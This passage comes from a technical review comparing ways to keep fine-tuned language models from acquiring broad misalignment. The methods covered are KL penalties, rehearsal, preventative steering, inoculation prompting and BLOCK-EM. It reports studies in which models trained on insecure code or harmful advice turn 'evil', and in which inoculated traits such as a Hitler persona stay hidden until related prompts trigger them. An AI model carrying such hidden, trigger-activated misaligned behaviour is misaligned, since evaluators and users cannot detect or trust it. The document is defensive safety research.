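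Removing a direction can also amount to adding it. If the base model's activation along that direction is −2, setting it to zero has the same immediate effect as adding 2. The developers of concept ablation later tested the effects on the activations and the gradient separately in their two models. In one model, removing the direction from the activations but letting the gradient through, as steering does, kept most of ablation's benefit. In the other, this had no benefit, but removing the direction only from the gradient recovered most of ablation's benefit. The developers don't know why the models differ.

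### Why steering and inoculation are not equivalent

Inoculation prompting looks like preventative steering carried out with words, but Grant and colleagues found several differences when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers.

The two methods differ in their effect on models that are already evil. The researchers first fine-tuned some models to show the trait, then trained them further on evil data with one of the two methods. Steering reduced the existing evil, as expected from the "add 6" row, while inoculation had no effect on it. Other researchers have seen inoculation reduce existing traits, so its lack of effect here may depend on the setting.

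Adding the persona vector and using an inoculation prompt also affect the gradients differently. Without a defence, training on evil data strengthens the evil direction. Adding the persona vector made training weaken it instead, while an inoculation prompt only brought the gradient along it close to zero. To test whether a near-zero gradient was enough to protect the model, Grant and colleagues edited the gradients directly. The trained model scored 76 out of 100 for evil with no edit, 9 when every update was forced to weaken the direction, and 78 when the direction was removed from the gradient. A near-zero gradient along one direction therefore can't explain why inoculation works. These edits made the models incoherent as training went on, so they are useful as evidence about mechanisms but not as a method.

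The prompts also lowered the loss on evil text, as Tan and colleagues' explanation requires, whereas steering at an effective strength could raise it. Grant and colleagues then turned the prompts into steering vectors by measuring the average shift they caused in the activations at each layer. Steering with these vectors gave a final evil score of 0.7, compared with 48.9 for the prompts under the same conditions, so a prompt must do something that its average effect on the activations doesn't capture.

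In a discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project offered another explanation, that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad persona. This resembles overshooting in the invented example. Grant and colleagues didn't see their prompts reverse the gradient in this way, but they allow that other prompts might. For now, there is a fairly precise explanation of how steering works, but not of how inoculation does.

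### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

An inoculation prompt works best when the model obeys it. Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which the model couldn't or wouldn't.

- They trained a model on French written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher, which it couldn't produce on request.
- They trained a chat model on hate speech in capital letters. They wanted only the capitals, but the model's safety training made it refuse requests for hate speech.
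- They trained a raw pretrained model on sycophantic answers in capital letters. Such models follow instructions unreliably.

Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these three tests, and preventative steering did well in two of them. Inoculation adapters did well in all three, because an adapter can learn a trait that no instruction produces. In the cipher test, the models began to produce ordinary French even though their training data contained no unencoded French.

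These methods have another limit with sycophancy, because a model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim may still not give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely led to genuine correction on questions about greatest common divisors.

### When the prompt suppresses everything

Some of the benefit of inoculation may come from repeating the same sentence in every training example, because the model can learn to behave in the new way only when that sentence is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this effect conditionalisation, and it affects both wanted and unwanted traits. In one of the paper's seven replications, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed the traits taught by the data. In another, a fixed instruction to speak Spanish suppressed writing in capital letters as well as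 speaking Spanish.

To keep any fixed sentence from acting as a cue, the researchers reworded the instruction thousands of times. This restored the wanted traits, but in most tests it also restored the unwanted ones. With insecure code, rewording entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment.

Grant and colleagues got the opposite result. Neither random sentences nor prompts about other traits protected their models. They rotated five prompts instead of using one, and found that the number of prompts, adapter rank and training length all affected the outcome. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts asking for the trait protected more than placebos did. Conditionalisation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a developer who sees a trait disappear should still check whether the useful skill has disappeared too.

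### Traits that return under related prompts

A prompt can bring back a trait that inoculation appears to have removed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

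Their most extreme example used 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions requested the answer in an unusual format, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in that format. They then inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies without the prompt, but in nearly 100% with it. Some models also did so at a substantial rate under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the trait appeared only under very similar wording.

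Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. Under that instruction, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

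*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of prompts that bring a trait back. In one version, examples with the unwanted trait get an inoculation prompt tied to a password, and clean examples get wrong passwords.

Inoculation adapters have a more basic advantage, because the developer deletes the adapter that the trait might have become attached to. Riché and colleagues tried to revive the trait with negations of the inoculation prompt, sentences with the same structure, shared keywords and prompts on the same subject. The basic adapter added no triggers in three tests, while inoculation prompting added many. An automated search through long conversations also found no triggers for the adapter that the original model didn't already have. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers. The adapter variant that best preserved wanted behaviour did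 have visible triggers.

### Re-emergence under prolonged training

BLOCK-EM's results come from a single pass through the training data. When its developers continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations: the features' meaning might have changed, later layers might have adapted to bypass the constraint, or earlier layers might have started using other directions in the 20th layer that the penalty didn't cover.

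The first explanation seems unlikely, because the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well. They tested the second by freezing every layer after the 20th, but misalignment still returned. To test the third, they ran the misaligned model and, at each token, replaced its 20th-layer activations with the base model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the cause must lie at or before that layer.

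A new search then found more features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. This evidence favours the third explanation and suggests that a developer may need to repeat the search as training continues. Overtraining is a particular danger for this kind of method, because penalising 20 features leaves many other ways for the model to learn the unwanted behaviour.

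### How the two families differ

A method that targets a trait requires the developer to name the trait before training. An inoculation prompt needs only a sentence, whereas steering needs contrasting answers and an adapter needs a dataset. Concept ablation requires less foresight, because the directions come from the model and the developer doesn't need an example of the misbehaviour. Someone must still recognise a direction as harmful, however. Methods that keep the model close to its base require a base model that behaves acceptably and, in some cases, well-chosen anchor prompts.

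Trait-targeted methods allow more changes than a KL penalty does. A model can switch to French, adopt a new format or answer at a different length without any penalty. It can also improve on its base model. In the paper that introduced preventative steering, adding the sycophancy vector while training a model on correct medical advice reduced sycophancy from its original level to about zero. A KL penalty on prompts that test for flattery would have opposed that improvement.

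This freedom leaves the model with little protection against faults that nobody foresaw, though traits overlap somewhat. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the evil vector reduced sycophancy nearly as well as the sycophancy vector, but the sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. The researchers could predict this from the gradients before training. BLOCK-EM's features also transferred between subjects, but the problem in all six was the same broad misalignment. A targeted method might even cause drift of its own. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the developers of preventative steering measured capabilities but not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

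The two families also tend to fail differently. A closeness method can block wanted learning, preserve the base model's faults or fail to cover prompts unlike its anchors. A trait-targeted method can leave the trait hidden until a cue triggers it, or leave another way for the trait to emerge. Closeness methods can leave hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with GPT-4.1's own answers to ordinary requests, which is a form of rehearsal. Without a special prompt, fewer than 2.1% of the tuned GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 31.2% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Developers using either family should include prompts that resemble the training data in their tests.

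Like a KL penalty, BLOCK-EM runs a frozen copy of the base model and penalises departures from it. But it compares only 20 features and penalises each one only for moving in the harmful direction. A developer must first produce a misaligned model to use it, so, like the other targeted methods, it doesn't address faults the developer doesn't know about. It also can't make the model better than the base model on those features, because the penalty is zero once they return to the base model's level.

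KL-then-steer, an early combination of the two ideas, used a KL penalty to reduce the side effects of steering. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) aimed to add a harmlessness vector to Llama-2-chat-7B whenever a prompt looked suspicious. Strong steering made the model's answers worse, which would be a problem when a classifier flagged an innocent prompt by mistake. To avoid this, they trained the model on harmless prompts with steering vectors of random strength applied, minimising KL(steered || original). They then steered the trained model at deployment. The best version reduced jailbreak success by 44% and lowered the score on a conversational quality test by only 1.5%.

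Stickland and colleagues weren't teaching the model a narrow task, so their result doesn't show how well the combination would limit drift from fine-tuning. The combination does make use of a limitation of anchor prompts, which is that the penalty doesn't hold everywhere. If it had, it would have cancelled the steering vector on jailbreaks too. The vector kept its effect there because the harmless prompts used in training were so unlike the attacks.

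## Experiments that compare the two kinds of method

Three papers from 2026 test a KL penalty and several trait-targeted methods on the same models and data. They rank the methods differently, largely because they use different criteria for how the fine-tuned model should behave on unrelated prompts.

### Harmful advice confined to one field

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* looks for a safeguard that a company could apply by default when customers fine-tune its models through an online interface. The company often can't tell from a customer's data whether training on it will cause broad misalignment. The safeguard must also let customers teach the model unusual things, since that is why they are fine-tuning it.

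The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked it 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions from the training field. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. The researchers counted answers below 50 for coherence as incoherent, and coherent answers below 30 for alignment as misaligned. Ideally, the model would be misaligned only in the training field, where misaligned answers would show that it had learned the task.

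These are the results for legal advice. The KL penalty used the task data with a coefficient of 0.1, and each form of rehearsal added 5% extra examples.

| Method | General questions: misaligned | General questions: incoherent | Legal questions: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08% | 1.08% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.29% | 22.67% | 22.73% |
| KL penalty | 2.21% | 2.25% | 8.73% |
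| Preventative steering with an evil persona vector | 1.00% | 5.67% | 3.93% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 13.63% | 18.07% |
| Rehearsal, random examples | 2.33% | 19.97% | 21.20% |
| Rehearsal, the original model's own answers | 2.54% | 14.54% | 23.43% |
| Rehearsal, examples selected by loss gap (Interleaving++) | 0.79% | 15.02% | 21.73% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper elsewhere reports 2.96% and 9.20% for the same KL settings, instead of 2.21% and 8.73%, so differences of less than a point mean little.

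Rehearsal clearly did best on this dataset. The KL penalty and preventative steering stopped the misalignment from spreading, but they also removed most of the bad legal advice. The penalty did so because it was computed on the legal examples and so opposed learning them. Steering probably did so because harmful legal advice expresses the evil trait. The vector supplied that trait during training, so removing the vector afterwards also removed much of the advice. The results on insecure code fit this explanation. Writing insecure code depends less on an openly malicious character, and steering kept 51.28% misalignment in the training field on that dataset, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

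Across the four datasets, general misalignment fell by an average of 96.6% with steering, 94.3% with Interleaving++ and about 91.5% with the KL penalty. But the comparison between steering and the KL penalty depends heavily on the strengths the researchers chose. They tried five strengths of each, so settings that left similar amounts of general misalignment can be paired.

| Training data | General misalignment (KL / steering) | Misalignment in the training field (KL / steering) | General incoherence (KL / steering) |
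|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2.96% / 3.38% | 9.20% / 8.93% | 1.79% / 8.79% |
| Security | 2.04% / 2.04% | 6.57% / 7.47% | 1.79% / 7.50% |
| Medical | 1.58% / 1.46% | 35.77% / 49.53% | 0.54% / 1.12% |
| Code | 0.54% / 0.58% | 50.23% / 51.08% | 0.62% / 17.86% |

At matched strengths, the two methods reduced task performance by about the same amount on three of the four datasets, and steering reduced it less on medical advice. Models trained with the KL penalty gave more coherent answers on all four. This is a good result for a penalty that uses no information about what evil looks like, although these are single runs too. The comparison also shows that using one coefficient for every dataset can make a method look worse than it is. At 0.1, the KL penalty halved the rate of insecure code, while at 0.03 it preserved nearly all of that rate and still removed 87% of the general misalignment.

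### Rehearsal with the model's own answers

Azarbal and colleagues left open how well rehearsal would work if the base model had written the added answers. *In-Training Defenses* provides some evidence on this. In one version, the original Qwen model answered a random sample of prompts from the general instruction dataset, and the researchers mixed these answers into the task data.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, this limited misalignment about as well as the dataset's own answers did, but less well than Interleaving++. (The paper's main comparison gives a lower figure of 1.33% for legal advice, but that figure matches the run with 20% added data, not 5%.) The results were better on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, again with single runs and 5% added data.

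| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning: general misalignment | Own answers: misaligned / incoherent | Interleaving++: misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.18% | 0% / 0.09% | 0.33% / 5.25% |
| Legal | 40.83% | 3.75% / 1.67% | 4.01% / 6.64% |
| Medical | 35.42% | 11.38% / 4.25% | 7.89% / 7.94% |
| Security | 40.83% | 5.33% / 1.33% | 5.68% / 10.98% |

For the larger model, mixing in its own answers limited misalignment about as well as mixing in the selected examples on three datasets, and led to fewer incoherent answers on all four. It also doesn't require a set of misaligned models. The paper recommends Interleaving++ overall, but for the larger model the simpler method looks at least as attractive. Neither result shows whether rehearsal beats a KL penalty computed on the same general prompts, because the researchers computed their penalty only on the task data.

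Model size also changed the result for inoculation prompting. On legal advice, the method reduced general misalignment by about a third in the smaller model and by 89% in the larger one. A ranking of methods from one model may therefore not hold for another, even within the same family.

### Tasks that contradict the base model

The paper's harmless tasks test whether a safeguard prevents ordinary learning. One is a set of arithmetic exercises that changes what the symbols mean. Tier 0 keeps their usual meanings. Tier 1 swaps plus and times, so that 4 + 2 equals 8, and tiers 2 and 3 rearrange more of the symbols.

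| Method | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.82% | 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.00% | 30.00% | 34.30% | 37.68% |
| KL penalty on the task data | 48.20% | 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Preventative steering | 36.80% | 34.88% | 31.80% | 39.23% |
| Interleaving++ | 37.10% | 36.14% | 32.50% | 38.45% |

The KL penalty gave the best score with ordinary arithmetic but prevented all learning of the new rules. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference between 0% and 30% or more appeared in three tiers and is too large to be noise.

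As in the earlier test on news questions, the limit on the model's confidence can't fully explain this. Even if the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, a coefficient of 0.1 still allows the fine-tuned model to give it a probability of about 0.91 with one direction of the divergence and 0.69 with the other. The penalty probably kept training from getting close to those probabilities.

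The researchers expected similar trouble with questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that post-training data rarely include. The original model matched none of the reference answers exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.60%, the KL penalty to 44.55% and preventative steering to 48.80%. The researchers confirmed the gain from steering by repeating the experiment with five seeds, but they didn't include the KL penalty in the repeat, so its small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was measured in only one run.

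A likely reason for the difference is that in the Faroese test the model has to copy a short answer from a passage. A chat model may already give the right words a fair probability and lose marks mainly for phrasing or length. The altered arithmetic requires tokens that the original model gives very low probability. If this is right, a task-data penalty does more damage when the base model gives the new answers a lower probability, and answers in a rare language do not necessarily have a low probability.

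### Reinforcement learning

Preventative steering did worst in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and a set format. The following figures are averages over three seeds, each tested on 100 held-out problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.33% |
| GRPO alone | 90.66% |
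| With preventative steering, strength 1 | 66.00% |
| With preventative steering, strength 5 | 38.33% |
| With a KL penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 87.66% |
| With a KL penalty, coefficient 1.0 | 61.3% |
| With rehearsal, 20% extra data | 93.66% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00% |

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so steering also changes the text that the model learns from. Strong steering towards evil probably made those answers worse, leaving few correct ones to reward. Reward collapsed during the steered runs, although accuracy varied by about 10 points between seeds.

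These problems would not have made the model misaligned, so the experiment measures only the drawbacks of each safeguard. Inoculation prompting had none here, but Riché and colleagues cite findings that such prompts can lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning.

### BLOCK-EM against a KL penalty

*BLOCK-EM* also aims for a model that gives bad advice within the training field and behaves well elsewhere. Its researchers compared their feature penalty with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering after training and a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets and tried a range of strengths, including eight KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1. For each strength, they averaged the results over the datasets and plotted the fall in general misalignment against the change in task performance.

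This design is fairer than testing each method at one fixed strength, because it shows the whole trade-off. At comparable task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any alternative. For the same reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty typically lost more task performance and left a higher training loss. The comparison with KL appears only in graphs, so the advantage is hard to quantify precisely.

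The KL penalty presumably used the task data, since the paper cites *In-Training Defenses* for the method. If so, the result is evidence against penalising divergence on the bad advice itself, but not much evidence about penalising it on anchor prompts. The result also covers only short training. BLOCK-EM's protection weakened over further passes through the data, and the comparison doesn't show whether a KL penalty's protection would have lasted longer.

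BLOCK-EM also used information about the targeted misbehaviour, which a KL penalty does not use. It chose the features using 44 prompts about jailbreaks, deception and similar problems. The final test used 29 different prompts, but these covered much the same kinds of misbehaviour.

### A useful trait that should spread

Riché and colleagues, who think that narrow tests flatter the KL penalty, argue that developers rarely want a method that limits all generalisation.

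Their own nine tests each use training data with two traits that would both normally spread. The aim is for the model to show one trait everywhere and the other nowhere. In one test, the model should learn to state how confident it is without becoming poetic. In another, it should learn to cite academic sources without picking up malice from dangerous medical advice. The tests cover five model families.

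The KL penalty compared the tuned model with the original on 1,000 examples from No Robots, a general instruction dataset that shows neither trait. (The cipher test used 9,500.) The researchers penalised KL(tuned || base) and, for each test, kept whichever of three coefficients gave the highest value of

score = (share of the wanted trait gained) − (share of the unwanted trait gained).

The wanted share is measured against a model trained on clean data, and the unwanted share against a model trained normally on data with both traits. Each share lies between 0 and 1.

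To see how this treats closeness, suppose the original model answers English questions in English and never gives malicious answers. Suppose also that training on clean French data makes it always answer in French, and that ordinary training on the mixed data has the same effect but also makes 40% of its answers malicious.

| Model | Answers in French | Malicious answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
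| Original | 0% | 0% | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 40% | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Held close to the original | 20% | 4% | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Held back only from malice | 90% | 8% | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

A penalty that perfectly preserved the original behaviour would score zero, the same as having no safeguard. A firm whose customers write in English might still prefer the third model to the fourth.

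The KL penalty came last overall among the four existing methods, even though the researchers chose its coefficient using the same scores they reported. Trying a wider range of coefficients probably wouldn't have changed the outcome much, because a very strong penalty gives results close to the first row of the invented example, a very weak one gives results close to the second, and both rows score zero.

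Concept ablation fine-tuning, which targets a trait, also did worse on average than inoculation prompting and preventative steering, so the result doesn't show that trait-targeted methods always do better, even by this criterion. Results varied greatly between tests, and the researchers say that the confidence intervals for the averages are too wide to support firm conclusions beyond their nine tests. The intervals for individual tests reflect variation between answers, not between repeated training runs.

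### How the success criterion changes the ranking

One developer may want a change in behaviour that another considers drift, as with the tax model that answered everything in French, so no general ranking of methods can satisfy both.

The results also depend on whether harmful advice in the training field counts as wanted or unwanted. *In-Training Defenses* scored preventative steering lower because it reduced the rate of bad legal advice from 22.73% to 3.93%. Riché and colleagues count dangerous sports advice as unwanted even in the training field, so a similar reduction would be an improvement in their tests. A developer who had collected bad legal advice by accident would also want its rate to fall.

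Riché and colleagues are right about what the narrow tests reward. A high score shows that a method can keep a change within its field, but not that it can choose which changes should spread. Their claim that developers rarely want to limit generalisation is much weaker. A firm that fine-tunes a model to extract dates from invoices, answer tax questions or write code for chip design usually doesn't want to change how the model discusses poetry. Even a harmless change outside the task means extra testing, and perhaps complaints from users who liked the old answers.

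None of the nine tests covers that firm's case, because in all of them the wanted trait was meant to appear on every subject. The KL penalty's last place therefore depends partly on the choice of tests. Its average rank could be quite different if half the tests used narrow tasks and half used traits meant to spread.

Rankings also depend on which data the researchers used to compute the penalty, and a table that lists only "KL" doesn't show this. A penalty on task data can keep the model from learning the task, while one on general prompts works against traits that should spread beyond the training task.

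### What the comparisons leave out

In all three papers, a method the authors had proposed did best: Interleaving++, BLOCK-EM and inoculation adapters. This needn't mean that the alternatives were treated unfairly. Riché and colleagues tuned the existing methods more than their own, and trained one inoculation adapter for each test without choosing among several. But researchers know their own method best and tend to study problems that suit it. The papers also didn't compare these three methods with each other, so they can't establish which is best.

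All three comparisons also measure the harm that the targeted methods were designed to prevent. The evil vector was tested on questions about evil, and the inoculation adapters carried the trait that the final test measured. None of the tests introduced a second fault that the developer hadn't named. The main reason to choose a closeness method is protection against unforeseen faults, so the comparisons omit the case where it should have the greatest advantage.

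None of the papers directly measured whether the model kept its ordinary style. They measured coherence, and *BLOCK-EM* also counted refusals, but a model can give coherent answers that are half their former length or in a different format. The coherence results show that a method targeting one trait can miss other changes. After the model in *In-Training Defenses* was trained on secure code, only 1.34% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but 10.68% were incoherent, compared with 1.08% for the original model.

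A direct test would take little effort. A developer could collect ordinary user prompts, answer them with both models, and compare the length, language, format and refusal rate of the answers, along with the divergence per response. Without such measurements, claims that a targeted method or a KL penalty preserves the rest of the model's behaviour remain untested.

### Which method suits which aim

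The recommendations below are inferences from these experiments and the earlier ones. Nobody has tested them as a set.

For a narrow task that should leave other answers unchanged, the best starting points are a KL penalty on anchor prompts close to the task, or rehearsal with the base model's own answers. Turner and colleagues' results support the penalty, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen results support rehearsal. A KL penalty on the task data is acceptable when the base model already gives the right answers fairly high probability. It is a poor choice when the task redefines something the model has already learned, and a poor default for a company that doesn't know what its customers will train the model on.

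Some legitimate tasks resemble the harm, such as writing a villain's dialogue or producing bad advice to train a detector. For these tasks, an evil persona vector may remove the skill along with the side effects, as it did with legal advice. Rehearsal is safer because it preserved the behaviour in the training field on all four datasets. BLOCK-EM is another option when training makes a single pass through the data, if the developer can run the feature search or reuse a published set of features.

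A trait-targeted method is the natural choice when the data teach a useful habit that should spread and a bad one that shouldn't. An inoculation prompt is the easiest to try if the model will act on it. An inoculation adapter is worth the extra training when no prompt can produce the trait, or when hidden triggers would be dangerous. The adapter may keep less of the useful habit, so the developer should measure both habits.

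The mathematics experiment is strong evidence against steering a model towards a bad trait during reinforcement learning, while the model writes its own training answers. Steering harmed learning far more than rehearsal or a weak KL penalty did. The experiment contained no misalignment to prevent, so it can't show which of these methods prevents misalignment best.

When the developer can't say what might go wrong, keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model is probably the better choice, provided that the base model behaves acceptably. This recommendation is based on how the methods work, because the three papers tested only faults that the researchers had named in advance.

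Many projects have a mixed aim, such as a model that answers everything in French but otherwise stays the same. An ordinary KL penalty discourages the switch to French, while a method aimed at malice leaves length, tone and refusals free to change. A developer could instead change the reference, comparing the tuned model on each anchor prompt with the base model instructed to answer in French, and using anchor answers that are also in French. Switching to French would then add little to the penalty, which would still limit other changes. This is close to self-distillation with an instructed teacher, and it would work only if the base model follows the instruction well. None of the three papers tested it.
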